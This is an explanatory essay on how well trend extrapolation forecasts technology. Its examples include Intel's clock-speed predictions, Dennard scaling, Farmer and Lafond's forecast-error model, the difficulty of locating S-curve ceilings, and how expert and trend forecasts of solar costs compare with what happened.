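In 1989 Intel extended 20 years of data to forecast that the microprocessor of 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at 0.25 GHz. The Pentium 4, released late in 2000, had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz, according to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*. The transistor forecast was too high by less than a fifth, while the clock speed forecast was too low by a factor of six.

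A later Intel paper, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), forecast that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform over a trillion operations per second. Intel's top desktop processor in 2010, the Core i7-980X, had 1.17 billion transistors, ran at 3.33 GHz and could perform about 160 billion simple arithmetic operations per second at peak. The transistor forecast was right again, but this time the clock forecast was too high by a factor of six to nine.

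Shorter-term forecasts failed too. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* describes what Intel expected within five years. In August 2001, an Intel executive still expected the Pentium 4 design to reach 10 GHz (Grevstad 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*), but Intel never sold a Pentium 4 faster than 3.8 GHz.

The 1989 forecast was too low because clock speed depended on processor design as well as manufacturing. Yu (1996), also of Intel, reported that manufacturing had progressed about as expected, while new processor designs had pushed clock speeds well past the forecast. According to Gelsinger, clock speeds rose about 50-fold over the 1990s, with a factor of about 13 coming from manufacturing and about 4 from design.

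The later forecasts were too high because of a change in the physics. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. Suppose every length and the voltage shrink by a factor $\kappa$. Capacitance also falls by $\kappa$, and the transistor can switch $\kappa$ times faster. Power per transistor then changes by

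$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\times\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\times\kappa=\frac{1}{\kappa^2}$$

The area of each transistor falls by $\kappa^2$ as well, so a square millimetre of chip produces as much heat as before. This relationship is called Dennard scaling. A typical generation shrank lengths by 30% ($\kappa \approx 1.4$), so chip makers could fit twice as many transistors in the same area and run clocks 40% faster without producing more heat.

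Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. To run at a lower voltage, it has to turn on more easily, which makes the leakage grow exponentially. The insulating layers had also thinned to a couple of molecules, so electrons tunnelled through them, as Moore described in 2006.

With the voltage fixed, the formula shows why clock speeds stopped rising while component counts kept growing. If a new generation still raises clock speed by a factor of $\kappa$, each transistor uses as much power as before, and there are twice as many per square millimetre, so heat per square millimetre doubles. If clock speed stays the same, power per transistor falls by a factor of $\kappa$, and heat per square millimetre rises by only 40%. Designers could handle that increase by using better materials and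 switching off idle parts of the chip. They used the additional transistors for memory and for several processors, or cores, side by side.

Gelsinger had anticipated much of this. In the same 2001 paper, he calculated that if transistor counts, chip sizes and clock speeds all kept to their trends, chips would need far too much power to be practical. He also proposed putting several processors on one chip, but he kept the forecast of 20 to 30 GHz.

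Checking whether several forecasts can all be true takes little effort, and Moore gives an example. At a 1964 conference, one executive forecast that the industry would produce 750 million logic gates a year within about a decade. Another forecast 250,000 gates per wafer, and a third forecast a cost of $10 per wafer. Together, these forecasts implied that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. The forecast of 750 million gates was the one that failed. It was far too low, although Moore had thought the executive who made it was the most perceptive of the three.

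By 2013 the roadmap's contributors expected clock speeds to rise by only 4% a year. Even that was optimistic for desktop computers. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, a rise of about 2.5% a year from the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4. Single-core speed grew faster than clock speed because designers got more work out of each cycle, but its growth also slowed. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, it grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% from 2003 to 2011 and 7% from 2011 to 2018, so the doubling time went from 20 months to about ten years.

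### Energy, cost and computation per dollar

The energy used in one operation is roughly proportional to $CV^2$. Under Dennard scaling it falls by a factor of $\kappa^3$, or nearly three, per generation, but with the voltage fixed it falls by a factor of only 1.4. Energy efficiency should therefore have improved more slowly after Dennard scaling ended, and it did. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2011 that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009. Koomey later estimated that the doubling time since 2000 was more than 2.5 years.

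For decades, cost per transistor followed one of the steadiest trends in computing. Moore said in a 2003 speech (Intel's *Keynote Transcript*) that it had fallen from about a dollar to 0.2 millionths of a dollar. By 2006 he put the average at about 0.1 millionths. That means the cost had halved roughly every year and a half since the late 1960s, when it was a dollar.

Moore had worried since at least 1995 that rising costs would end the trend before physical limits did. A typical piece of production equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. To show that the industry's sales could not keep pace, he extrapolated their growth, which put them at 10% of world output in 2025 and 100% by mid-century. He expected growth to slow before sales went much above 1% of world output, and in 2024 they were about 0.6%.

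His concern about cost now looks justified. Milind Shah of Google argued in 2023 that the cost per transistor had barely fallen since the chip generation of around 2012. If so, a buyer could learn little about price from an accurate forecast of transistor counts.

Computation per dollar is closer to what buyers care about. Most AI systems run on graphics processors. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examined 470 graphics processor models released from 2006 to 2021 and found that peak operations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. This is slower than the 18-month doubling that people often quote as Moore's law, but the trend continued after the end of Dennard scaling because graphics processors gain speed by doing many operations at once.

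Over a much longer period, computing seems to have improved faster than exponentially, with the doubling time getting shorter. Nagy and colleagues tested this in 2011 on six long series covering storage, transmission and computation, five of which began in the nineteenth century. They ruled out a constant doubling time for all six and found the data consistent with a shrinking one.

Such data could also reflect a sudden change from slow to fast growth, which looks like acceleration if one fits a single smooth curve to both periods. In 2007 the economist William Nordhaus compared computing performance back to calculation by hand and found a sharp break around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Only the smooth curve gives forecasters a reason to expect still shorter doubling times, and the slowdowns since 2000 count against it.

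Some of the charts used to support claims of steady progress are also weaker evidence than they appear. The source note to one of Kurzweil's charts, *Microprocessor Cost per Transistor Cycle*, lists the clock speeds for 2001 to 2016 as data from the 2002 update of the industry roadmap, so most of those points were forecasts. If the update kept the forecasts from the 2001 roadmap, they were about three times the actual clock speed for 2010 and about seven times for 2016.

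### Did planning make Moore's law come true?

Many people in the industry thought Moore's law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Gelsinger said so at a trade show in 2002, as Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002) reported. A chip maker needs new machines and materials from hundreds of suppliers at the same time. A shared forecast gives all these companies a date to work towards, and none of them wants to be late.

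The 2001 edition of the roadmap acknowledges that companies treated its figures as targets to beat. The 1999 edition had scheduled chips with 130-nanometre features for 2002, and Semiconductor Digest reported that the industry got there a year early. Moore likewise says that once companies recognised that a new generation arrived every three years, they moved to two years to get ahead of each other. This is good evidence that forecasts affected the pace, though they were not exactly self-fulfilling, since companies beat them.

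Mollick gives more weight to competition. Before the late 1970s, if the few American firms that could make a new memory chip ran into trouble, that generation of chips arrived late. This nearly happened with the 64-kilobit chip, because American firms were trying techniques meant for the next generation. Japanese firms improved their existing designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. With rivals in several countries using different approaches, problems at one firm no longer delayed the industry.

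Planning can't explain the whole trend, since the fastest growth came before anyone planned around it. The number of components per chip doubled every year until 1975, and the first national roadmap dates from 1992. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anyone was paying attention to his 1975 forecast. Tuomi goes further and argues that Moore's law never drove the industry. In his view, chip makers developed under unusual economic conditions in which demand hardly limited them, and people later made the data fit the law. He is right that the law was less exact than its reputation suggests, but his argument doesn't easily explain why some companies openly sped up to beat the roadmap.

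Clock speed is a better test of whether planning made the forecasts come true. The roadmap set targets for both clock speed and transistors, and the same companies had strong reasons to meet both. Gelsinger forecast 30 GHz desktops by 2010 in the same speech as his remark about self-fulfilling prophecy, but they didn't arrive. The industry also planned for larger wafers and didn't build them. Planning seems to have helped companies use improvements that physics and budgets already allowed, but not to have made other improvements possible.

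Scoring every figure in the roadmap as a plain forecast would be unfair. Its contributors described it as a challenge, used red to mark targets that nobody knew how to reach, and warned readers not to treat these as certain. Some figures also depended on demand. Design & Reuse reported that the 1999 draft projected a terabit of memory per chip by 2014, until memory makers objected that the market wouldn't need it. A forecaster who uses such a figure needs to know whether it was a prediction or a goal.

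### How to choose a quantity

A forecaster should extrapolate a measured quantity that is close to what users want. Clock speed was a reasonable proxy for performance only while other parts of the computer sped up too. Gelsinger noted that processor clocks had risen 50-fold while the connection to memory had sped up less than tenfold, so a processor could wait for one piece of data for as long as it takes to run hundreds of instructions. Computation per dollar is a better choice for most buyers, though figures based on peak speed still exclude the time spent waiting for data.

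The unit should also mean the same thing in every year. Transistors are easy to count, but they do different jobs. Intel's 300 MHz Celeron processor of 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million. All the added transistors were used for memory. Operations per second are harder still to compare, since an operation can be anything from adding two short numbers to multiplying two long ones. When the most useful quantity has an unstable unit, it is safer to extrapolate a stable one, such as transistor count, and forecast separately how it relates to performance, so that the uncertainty in the second forecast stays visible.

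Finally, before plotting anything, the forecaster should write down the definition, including which products count and what date each one gets. Gelsinger counted only Intel's all-new processor designs and found a doubling time of 1.96 years, or about 23.5 months. Tuomi counted every Intel processor and found doubling times of about 22 months for the first decade, 33 months for the period after the 80386 of the mid-1980s, and 54 months across the early Pentium families.

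Moore's law is often quoted with a doubling time of 18 months, a figure Moore never used. By his account, a colleague at Intel combined the two-year doubling of transistors with rising clock speeds to estimate that performance would double every 18 months, and others then applied the figure to transistor counts. Starting from the 2,250 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, doubling every 18 months would give about 1.5 billion transistors in 2000, while doubling every two years would give 52 million. The Pentium 4, released that year, had 42 million.

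The same problem affects current figures. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 15.3 billion transistors in 2016. Its Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, but they are split between two pieces of silicon in one package. The doubling time is 2.1 years if we count transistors per package and 2.9 years if we count them per piece of silicon.

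## Fitting the curve and stating its error

After choosing a quantity, forecasters have to choose a curve and estimate how far off the forecast might be. Hindcasts, which forecast from a past year using only the data up to then, help with both. Even a short series yields many forecasts if hindcasts are made from every possible year for every later year in the series. If each fit uses six years of prices, a 30-year series yields 300 forecasts.

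### Six laws compared

Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to compare six laws on their 62 technologies. The first three were Moore's law in its general form, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year lag. The fourth, Goddard's law, relates cost to annual production instead of cumulative production, so progress comes from economies of scale and not from experience. The last two combine Wright's law with Goddard's (Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen) and with Moore's (Nordhaus).

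The score was the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome, so forecasting double the true cost counted as much as forecasting half. Wright's law performed best by a narrow margin. Goddard's law did worse at short forecast distances (the number of years between a forecast and the date it is for). The Sinclair combination did worse at long distances. Moore's law also did worse at long distances, but to a lesser extent, and the difference was on the edge of statistical significance.

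Nordhaus's law didn't make the final ranking. It fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors on the hidden years, the usual sign of overfitting. An additional parameter can let a curve follow accidents in the data that won't recur. A close fit to the past is therefore weak evidence for a forecasting method. This applies to newer methods too. Tsai and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and concluded that researchers need more evidence to say whether hybrids with machine learning beat the traditional curves.

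Wright's law won only narrowly, and even that margin overstates its advantage in real forecasting, because its hindcasts used production figures that a forecaster at the time would have had to guess. Errors also varied about ten times more between technologies than between laws. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

A forecast can start from the fitted line or from the latest price. Nagy and colleagues fitted a line to the whole series and read their forecasts off it. Solar prices had risen above the line by 2009, so their solar forecast begins with a sudden drop back to it. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price, which was more accurate on average, especially for forecasts of the near future.

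### Where the error comes from

Starting from the latest price makes sense if a shock to the price tends to last. Farmer and Lafond model cost this way, as a random walk with drift. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of the cost in year $t$. Each year it changes by a constant trend $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The shocks are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $K$. After $\tau$ years, the trend has contributed $\mu\tau$ and the shocks have added up:

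$$y_{t+\tau} = y_t + \mu\tau + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

The forecaster doesn't know $\mu$ and has to estimate it from the last $m$ yearly changes. The estimate is their average, which depends only on the two end points:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

The forecast is $y_t + \hat\mu\tau$. Subtracting it from the outcome leaves an error with two parts:

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

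The sum on the right is the noise still to come. It consists of $\tau$ independent shocks, so its variance is $\tau K^2$. The other part comes from getting the rate wrong. An average of $m$ changes has variance $K^2/m$, and multiplying the mistake by $\tau$ multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

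To compare a volatile technology with a calm one, Farmer and Lafond divide each error by $\hat K$, the noise estimated from the same $m$ changes. With few data, $\hat K$ is sometimes far too small, and dividing by it makes the error look huge. Allowing for this adds a small-sample factor, and the expected value of $(\mathcal{E}/\hat K)^2$ becomes

$$\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right) \times \frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

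The table shows the formula's results for forecasts ten years ahead. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) error as a ratio between outcome and forecast, using an estimated noise of 0.15, which is about right for solar panels.

| Yearly changes used ($m$) | Future noise ($\tau$) | Wrong rate ($\tau^2/m$) | Small-sample factor | Expected squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
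| 5 | 10 | 20 | 2.00 | 60 | Factor of 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.29 | 25.7 | Factor of 2.1 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.07 | 14.3 | Factor of 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 10 | Factor of 1.6 |

When $\tau = m$, as in a ten-year forecast based on ten years of changes, uncertainty about the rate contributes as much to the error as future noise does. At shorter distances, noise contributes more, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the distance. When the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, most of the error comes from the estimated rate, and it grows almost in proportion to the distance. More data reduce the uncertainty about the rate, but even an unlimited record would not reduce the future noise.

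### Checking the formula

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, using only five yearly changes for each fit to get as many forecasts as possible. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted.

To explain the gap, they dropped the assumption that shocks are independent. In many of the series, a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one. Yearly averages can produce this pattern by themselves, because a price drop in December affects mostly the next year's average. They let each shock carry over into the following year with weight $\theta$, so that $n_t = v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$, where the $v_t$ are independent. At long distances with plenty of data, this multiplies the expected squared error by about

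$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2}$$

which is 1.9 for $\theta = 0.63$, the value they adopted.

They chose $\theta = 0.63$ because it matched the hindcast errors. Averaging the values estimated from individual technologies gave only 0.25, which their tests rejected. So the hindcasts don't independently confirm the overall size of the errors. They do support how errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead, since one value of $\theta$ fit well over almost the whole range from one to 20 years. The high value may also compensate for something the model leaves out, such as lasting changes in the trend.

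The 6,391 forecasts also contain less information than 6,391 independent forecasts would, because they overlap and because long series produce far more of them than short ones. The lengths of the series imply that 1,270 forecasts, a fifth of the total, are about milk in the United States. Milk, aluminium, magnesium, transistors, memory chips and solar panels together account for 55%. Only nine technologies have records long enough for a 20-year forecast, and 54 of the 121 forecasts at that distance are about milk.

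Farmer and Lafond dealt with the overlap by simulating thousands of artificial datasets with the same structure. The overall pattern also held when they gave each technology equal weight and, in a separate test, when they discarded a random half of the technologies. The formula is therefore well supported for forecasts about a decade ahead. Beyond 11 years, there are signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast, but too little data to estimate by how much.

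### The 2013 solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar panels from 2013, when it was 82 cents per watt. They used 33 yearly changes, a trend of −0.10, noise of 0.15 and $\theta = 0.63$. The median forecast after $\tau$ years is $0.82\,e^{-0.10\tau}$ dollars. With $A$ standing for $\tau + \tau^2/m$, the variance of the logarithm of the price is

$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[A\left((1+\theta)^2 - \frac{2\theta}{m}\right) - 2\theta\right]$$

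For 2023, $A$ is 13.03 and the square bracket is 32.9. Multiplying the bracket by $0.15^2/1.397$ gives a variance of 0.529, so the standard deviation is 0.73. The table shows the same calculation for other years, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range of plus or minus two standard deviations.

| Year | Median price per watt | Standard deviation (log) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | 0.47 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
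| 2023 | $0.30 | 0.73 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2026 | $0.22 | 0.86 | $0.04 to $1.25 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | 1.03 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) put the 2023 cost of panels at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars. That is about 23 cents per watt in 2013 dollars, compared with a median forecast of 30 cents. The difference in logarithms is −0.26, so the cost was about 0.36 standard deviations below the median, well within the expected error.

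This was a good forecast, but it wasn't a hard test of the error range, because an outcome should fall within one standard deviation about two times in three and the 95% range for 2023 spans a factor of 18. The top of the range hardly moves between 2018 and 2030, because the growing uncertainty offsets the falling median. The method gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, even though prices had been falling for decades.

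Baumgärtner and Farmer report that forecasts of renewable costs made with this method have typically stayed within their 95% intervals. That is encouraging, but the forecasts cover only a few technologies, and successive years of one price series are not independent tests. A proper test of the intervals' width would require many technologies. If the width is right, about one outcome in 20 should fall outside.

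### Faster progress, larger errors

Solar panels improve quickly compared with most of the 53 technologies, and their price is also noisier than most. Farmer and Lafond found that the two go together. Across their data, the noise is roughly

$$K \approx 0.02 + 0.76\,|\mu|$$

They had no prior reason to expect this. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

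According to this relationship, a technology improving at 5% a year has noise of about 0.06, and one improving at 50% has noise of 0.40. With 30 years of data and independent shocks, a forecast ten years ahead is typically off by a factor of 1.2 for the slow technology and 4.3 for the fast one.

But it is slightly easier to predict when the fast technology will reach a given cost. Dividing the error in the logarithm of cost by the yearly rate of decline gives the error in years, which is about 4.2 for the slow technology and 2.9 for the fast one. The fast technology's cost forecast can be off by a factor of four, but its cost falls that much in about three years.

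The exact relationship is uncertain because only five of the 53 technologies improved by more than 30% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. None of the others improved by much more than 12%. The fast end of the line therefore depends on those five, nearly all of them in electronics.

### The missing technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the full record, including crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear power. That left 53. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which technologies to drop.

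How much this matters depends on whether trends are steady. Let $P$ be the total change in log cost over the $m$ years used for fitting, and $F$ the change over the $\tau$ years of the forecast. The error is $F - (\tau/m)P$. If the random-walk model is right, with a constant trend and independent shocks, its covariance with the change over the full record is

$$\tau K^2 - \frac{\tau}{m}\,mK^2 = 0$$

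We therefore can't tell whether a forecast was too high or too low from knowing that the technology improved over the full record. The exclusion slightly favours less noisy series, because the significance test also accounts for noise, but it is otherwise harmless.

If trends can change, excluding technologies whose costs show no overall fall removes the worst reversals from the test and keeps the milder slowdowns. Suppose the log cost of a technology falls by 0.10 a year for ten years and then rises by 0.10 a year for ten more. A forecast made at the midpoint for the end of the period would be wrong by a factor of 7.4, but the technology would be excluded because its cost ended where it began. If progress had merely slowed, from 0.15 a year to 0.05, the forecast would be wrong by a factor of 2.7 and the technology would probably be included. The cost of building coal plants did reverse,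 falling for decades before it began to rise around 1980.

Nor could a forecaster have applied the same significance test at the time. With five yearly changes and the long-run figures for solar panels, the test statistic is

$$\frac{0.10}{0.15/\sqrt{5}} \approx 1.49$$

and the threshold is 1.53. Even solar panels would have failed about half the time.

The published error range therefore applies to technologies that keep improving. Someone forecasting a young technology also needs to allow for the chance that it won't, like the 13 that made up a fifth of this dataset. That share may well be higher among technologies in general than among those with published cost curves.

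### Forecasting from production

Lafond and colleagues worked out the corresponding error for Wright's law. Let $X_i$ be the growth in the logarithm of cumulative production in year $i$, and $\sigma$ the noise that production leaves unexplained. If future production is known, the expected squared error is

$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\left(\sum_{\text{future}} X_i\right)^2}{\sum_{\text{past}} X_i^2}\right)$$

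If production keeps growing at the same steady rate, the fraction equals $\tau^2/m$, as it does for Moore's law. If future growth is twice as fast as past growth, the fraction is four times as large. With ten years of data and a ten-year forecast, this raises the bracket from 20 to 50 and the typical error by nearly 60%. So if a government plans to expand production much faster than before, the cost forecast under Wright's law is lower but less certain.

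Wright's law is easier to estimate when production is erratic, because the data then show how cost responds when growth speeds up or slows down. Cumulative production is usually too smooth to help much. Milk's cumulative production, an extreme case, grew by only 0.7% a year, so the fit attributes a long, slow fall in cost to very little additional experience. Taken literally, this means each doubling of cumulative production would cut the cost by 83%, but a doubling would take about a century.

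In hindcasts on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's, even though they gave Wright's law the true future production. The two laws' errors were usually similar in size and direction. Wright's law will probably lose its small advantage when future production also has to be forecast.

The two studies also use different values for the carry-over between years. The earlier study used 0.63, while Lafond and colleagues used the average of the individual estimates, which was 0.19 for Wright's law and 0.23 for Moore's. Going from 0.63 to 0.23 narrows the error range for Moore's law by about 13% on a logarithmic scale, but the 2023 solar price would still be within half a standard deviation of the median. Lafond and colleagues also found that the value that best matched the errors changed with the amount of data and the forecast distance,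 which suggests that the model is missing something.

### When one curve is not enough

Some costs combine parts that follow different trends. The cost of a wind farm includes the cost of the turbines and other costs, such as installation and permits. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that turbine costs had fallen by about 4% a year since 1980 but that the other costs had not fallen. For solar farms, both parts had fallen by about 12% a year.

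A cost made up of a falling part and a constant part doesn't follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If each part starts at half the total and the falling part drops by 4% a year, the total falls by 2% a year at first and by only about 1% a year after 25 years. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore forecast that wind power will cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and level off at about $35, whereas a single exponential fitted to its total cost would keep falling toward zero. They expect solar power to reach $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050, or $12 to $15 if its production slows as it matures.

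Adding components increases the risk of overfitting, so the researchers kept the models simple. They estimated one model for all countries instead of one for each, and checked the wind result by withholding recent data and forecasting it. The 35-dollar floor for wind power depends on installation and other costs staying flat, so the cost could fall further if developers find a cheaper way to put up large turbines.

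### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

The wind forecast can include a floor because the flat part of the cost curve is visible in the data, whereas the ceiling of an S-curve usually can't be seen in advance. The table shows two logistic curves that both start at 1 and have the same growth parameter, 0.3 a year, but have ceilings of 100 and 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ratio |
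|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 1.17 |
| 15 | 47.6 | 82.7 | 1.74 |
| 20 | 80.3 | 287.7 | 3.58 |
| 25 | 94.8 | 644.1 | 6.79 |

After five years, the curves differ by 3%, which 10% noise in the data would easily hide. A forecaster can also shrink the difference by adjusting the growth rate slightly. By the time the curves are clearly different, the lower one has already risen much of the way to its ceiling.

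Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 logistic curves with known ceilings and about 10% noise, then fitted each one to 50 data points. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the true value, and half of the estimates were between 20% and 55%. The fits also put the halfway point about three years too early. The forecasts followed the true curve until it reached roughly 20% of its ceiling, then fell below it. The estimated growth rate was about right, since even the early part of the curve shows how steep it is.

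Fitting the curve directly to the raw quantities, another common method, gave a better median estimate of 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 20% of the ceiling to 20 times it. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) examined the reliability of several published S-curve models. Wagenvoort cites its finding that fits to different stretches of the solar record produce very different forecasts, as one would expect from estimates this unstable.

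If the bias is predictable, a forecaster can correct for it. Wagenvoort simulates many curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short of the true ones, and scales up the original estimate to match. In simulations that stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median corrected estimate was about right, and half of the estimates were between 60% and 125% of the true ceiling. But the forecaster has to know what kind of noise the data contain, and the correction works less well when the noise is large. The noise in the solar record is about 0.5, compared with 0.1 in the simulations.

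Growth may not follow a logistic curve. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, found that wind and solar power in individual countries grew erratically at first, then took off and accelerated briefly, and stopped accelerating when they supplied about 3% of electricity. On a logistic curve, acceleration ends halfway to the ceiling, so a forecaster who assumed that shape would infer a ceiling of only about 6%.

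Data from other technologies can narrow the possibilities. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues collected 120 completed growth curves, which give a forecaster some idea of how growth usually slows, even when the technology in question shows no sign of slowing yet. The uncertainty is still large. Wagenvoort's resulting median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, with a 90% range from 13 trillion to 470 trillion.

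## Comparing trends with expert forecasts: the record in energy

An extrapolation that is likely to miss by a factor of two can still be the best forecast available. The usual alternative is to ask experts. Energy is a good field for comparing the two because governments and agencies have published dated forecasts for decades. Trend extrapolation predicted the cost of solar power much better than official models did. For nuclear power, however, experts made one of the worst forecasts on record by extrapolating.

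### Solar installations

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the solar projections in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook* with what countries later installed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017) reports that he found every outlook he checked since 2002 had assumed the industry would hardly grow or would even shrink. Each edition started from the latest, higher figure but again projected little growth.

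The table gives capacity added per year in gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts).

| IEA projection | Solar capacity added per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Below the 2013 level (about 40 GW) until at least 2035 | About 75 GW in 2016 |
| Early 2016 | 50 GW in 2016, levelling off from 2017 | About 75 GW in 2016, 100 GW in 2017 |
| 2018 | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| October 2025 | Nearly 600 GW in 2025, slightly less in 2026–28, almost 700 GW in 2030 | 605 GW in 2025 |
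| November 2026 | 3,600 GW in total over 2026–2031 | Not yet known |

The 2015 projection comes from pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, the 2016 one from Pulse Ghana, and the 2018 one from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The last two come from pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) and PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*.

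The older projections are scenarios, so in principle they only describe what would happen under stated policies. The main one assumed that governments would renew their existing policies as these expired. Koomey argues in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the results don't make sense even on that assumption. Installations had grown rapidly under those policies, so renewing them should have sustained some of the growth. Costs would also have kept falling, even with no growth in annual installations. Adding a constant 100 GW a year for two decades would raise the world's total from roughly 500 GW at the end of 2018 to 2,500 GW, or 2.3 doublings. With a cost reduction of 20 to 25% per doubling, solar power would become 40 to 50% cheaper. Koomey suspects that the model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid could take.

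Extrapolation would also have been wrong, but by overestimating solar growth. Lafond and colleagues assumed in their forecast that cumulative solar production would keep growing at a rate of 0.32 a year, though they acknowledged that most experts expected slower growth. Starting from about 140 GW at the end of 2013, that rate gives about 6,400 GW by the end of 2025. The actual total was about 2,900 GW, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of 2.2. The IEA's 2015 projection implies at most about 620 GW, which is too low by a factor of nearly five.

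Under Wright's law, an error of this size in production leads to a much smaller error in the forecast price. A factor of 2.2 is just over one doubling, so it changes the price by about a third.

Growth in yearly solar installations has now slowed sharply. Installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to SolarPower Europe figures reported in Grengy Solar's *Global Solar Additions Reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). SolarPower Europe, a trade association, counts more capacity than the IEA does. The IEA's latest forecast works out at about 600 GW a year if it covers six calendar years. It is flat like the IEA's earlier forecasts, but this time it could be right. China installed 61% of the 2025 total, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026), so the world figure depends heavily on Chinese policy. Some slowdown is also unavoidable.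 Solar power supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, but Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept growing at their recent exponential rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036.

### What models projected for solar costs

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) contains the largest comparison of projected and actual solar costs. It covers 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar plants would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams produced them with integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and emissions together and inform the UN climate panel's reports. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

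Small differences between these rates compound over time, so the table shows their effect over ten years. It also includes the long-run trend in panel prices, which is only a rough comparison because it covers panels alone.

| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 100) | Ratio to actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model projection | 2.6% | 77 | 3.9 |
| Fastest fall in any projection | Under 6% | Over 54 | Over 2.7 |
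| Long-run trend in panel prices | 10% | 35 | 1.8 |
| Actual | 15% | 20 | 1 |

Many of the models already used Wright's law, under which solar plants get cheaper as more are built. But when a model calculates the cheapest energy mix with future costs included, this effect makes it add solar plants implausibly fast. To prevent this, modellers limited how fast solar power could grow and set a floor below which its cost could not fall. Way and colleagues found that actual costs had repeatedly dropped below these floors. The limits all biased forecasts towards slower growth and higher costs, so averaging many models did not cancel the error.

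Experts may also have had a social reason for caution. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, a researcher named Gambhir says that experts risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years. A fall of 15% a year adds up to about 80% over ten years.

Trend forecasters did better but were also too cautious. The technology writer Ramez Naam extrapolated solar prices in 2011. Naam reports in *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (2020) that the 2020 price was less than half his forecast and less than a quarter of the IEA's 2010 forecast.

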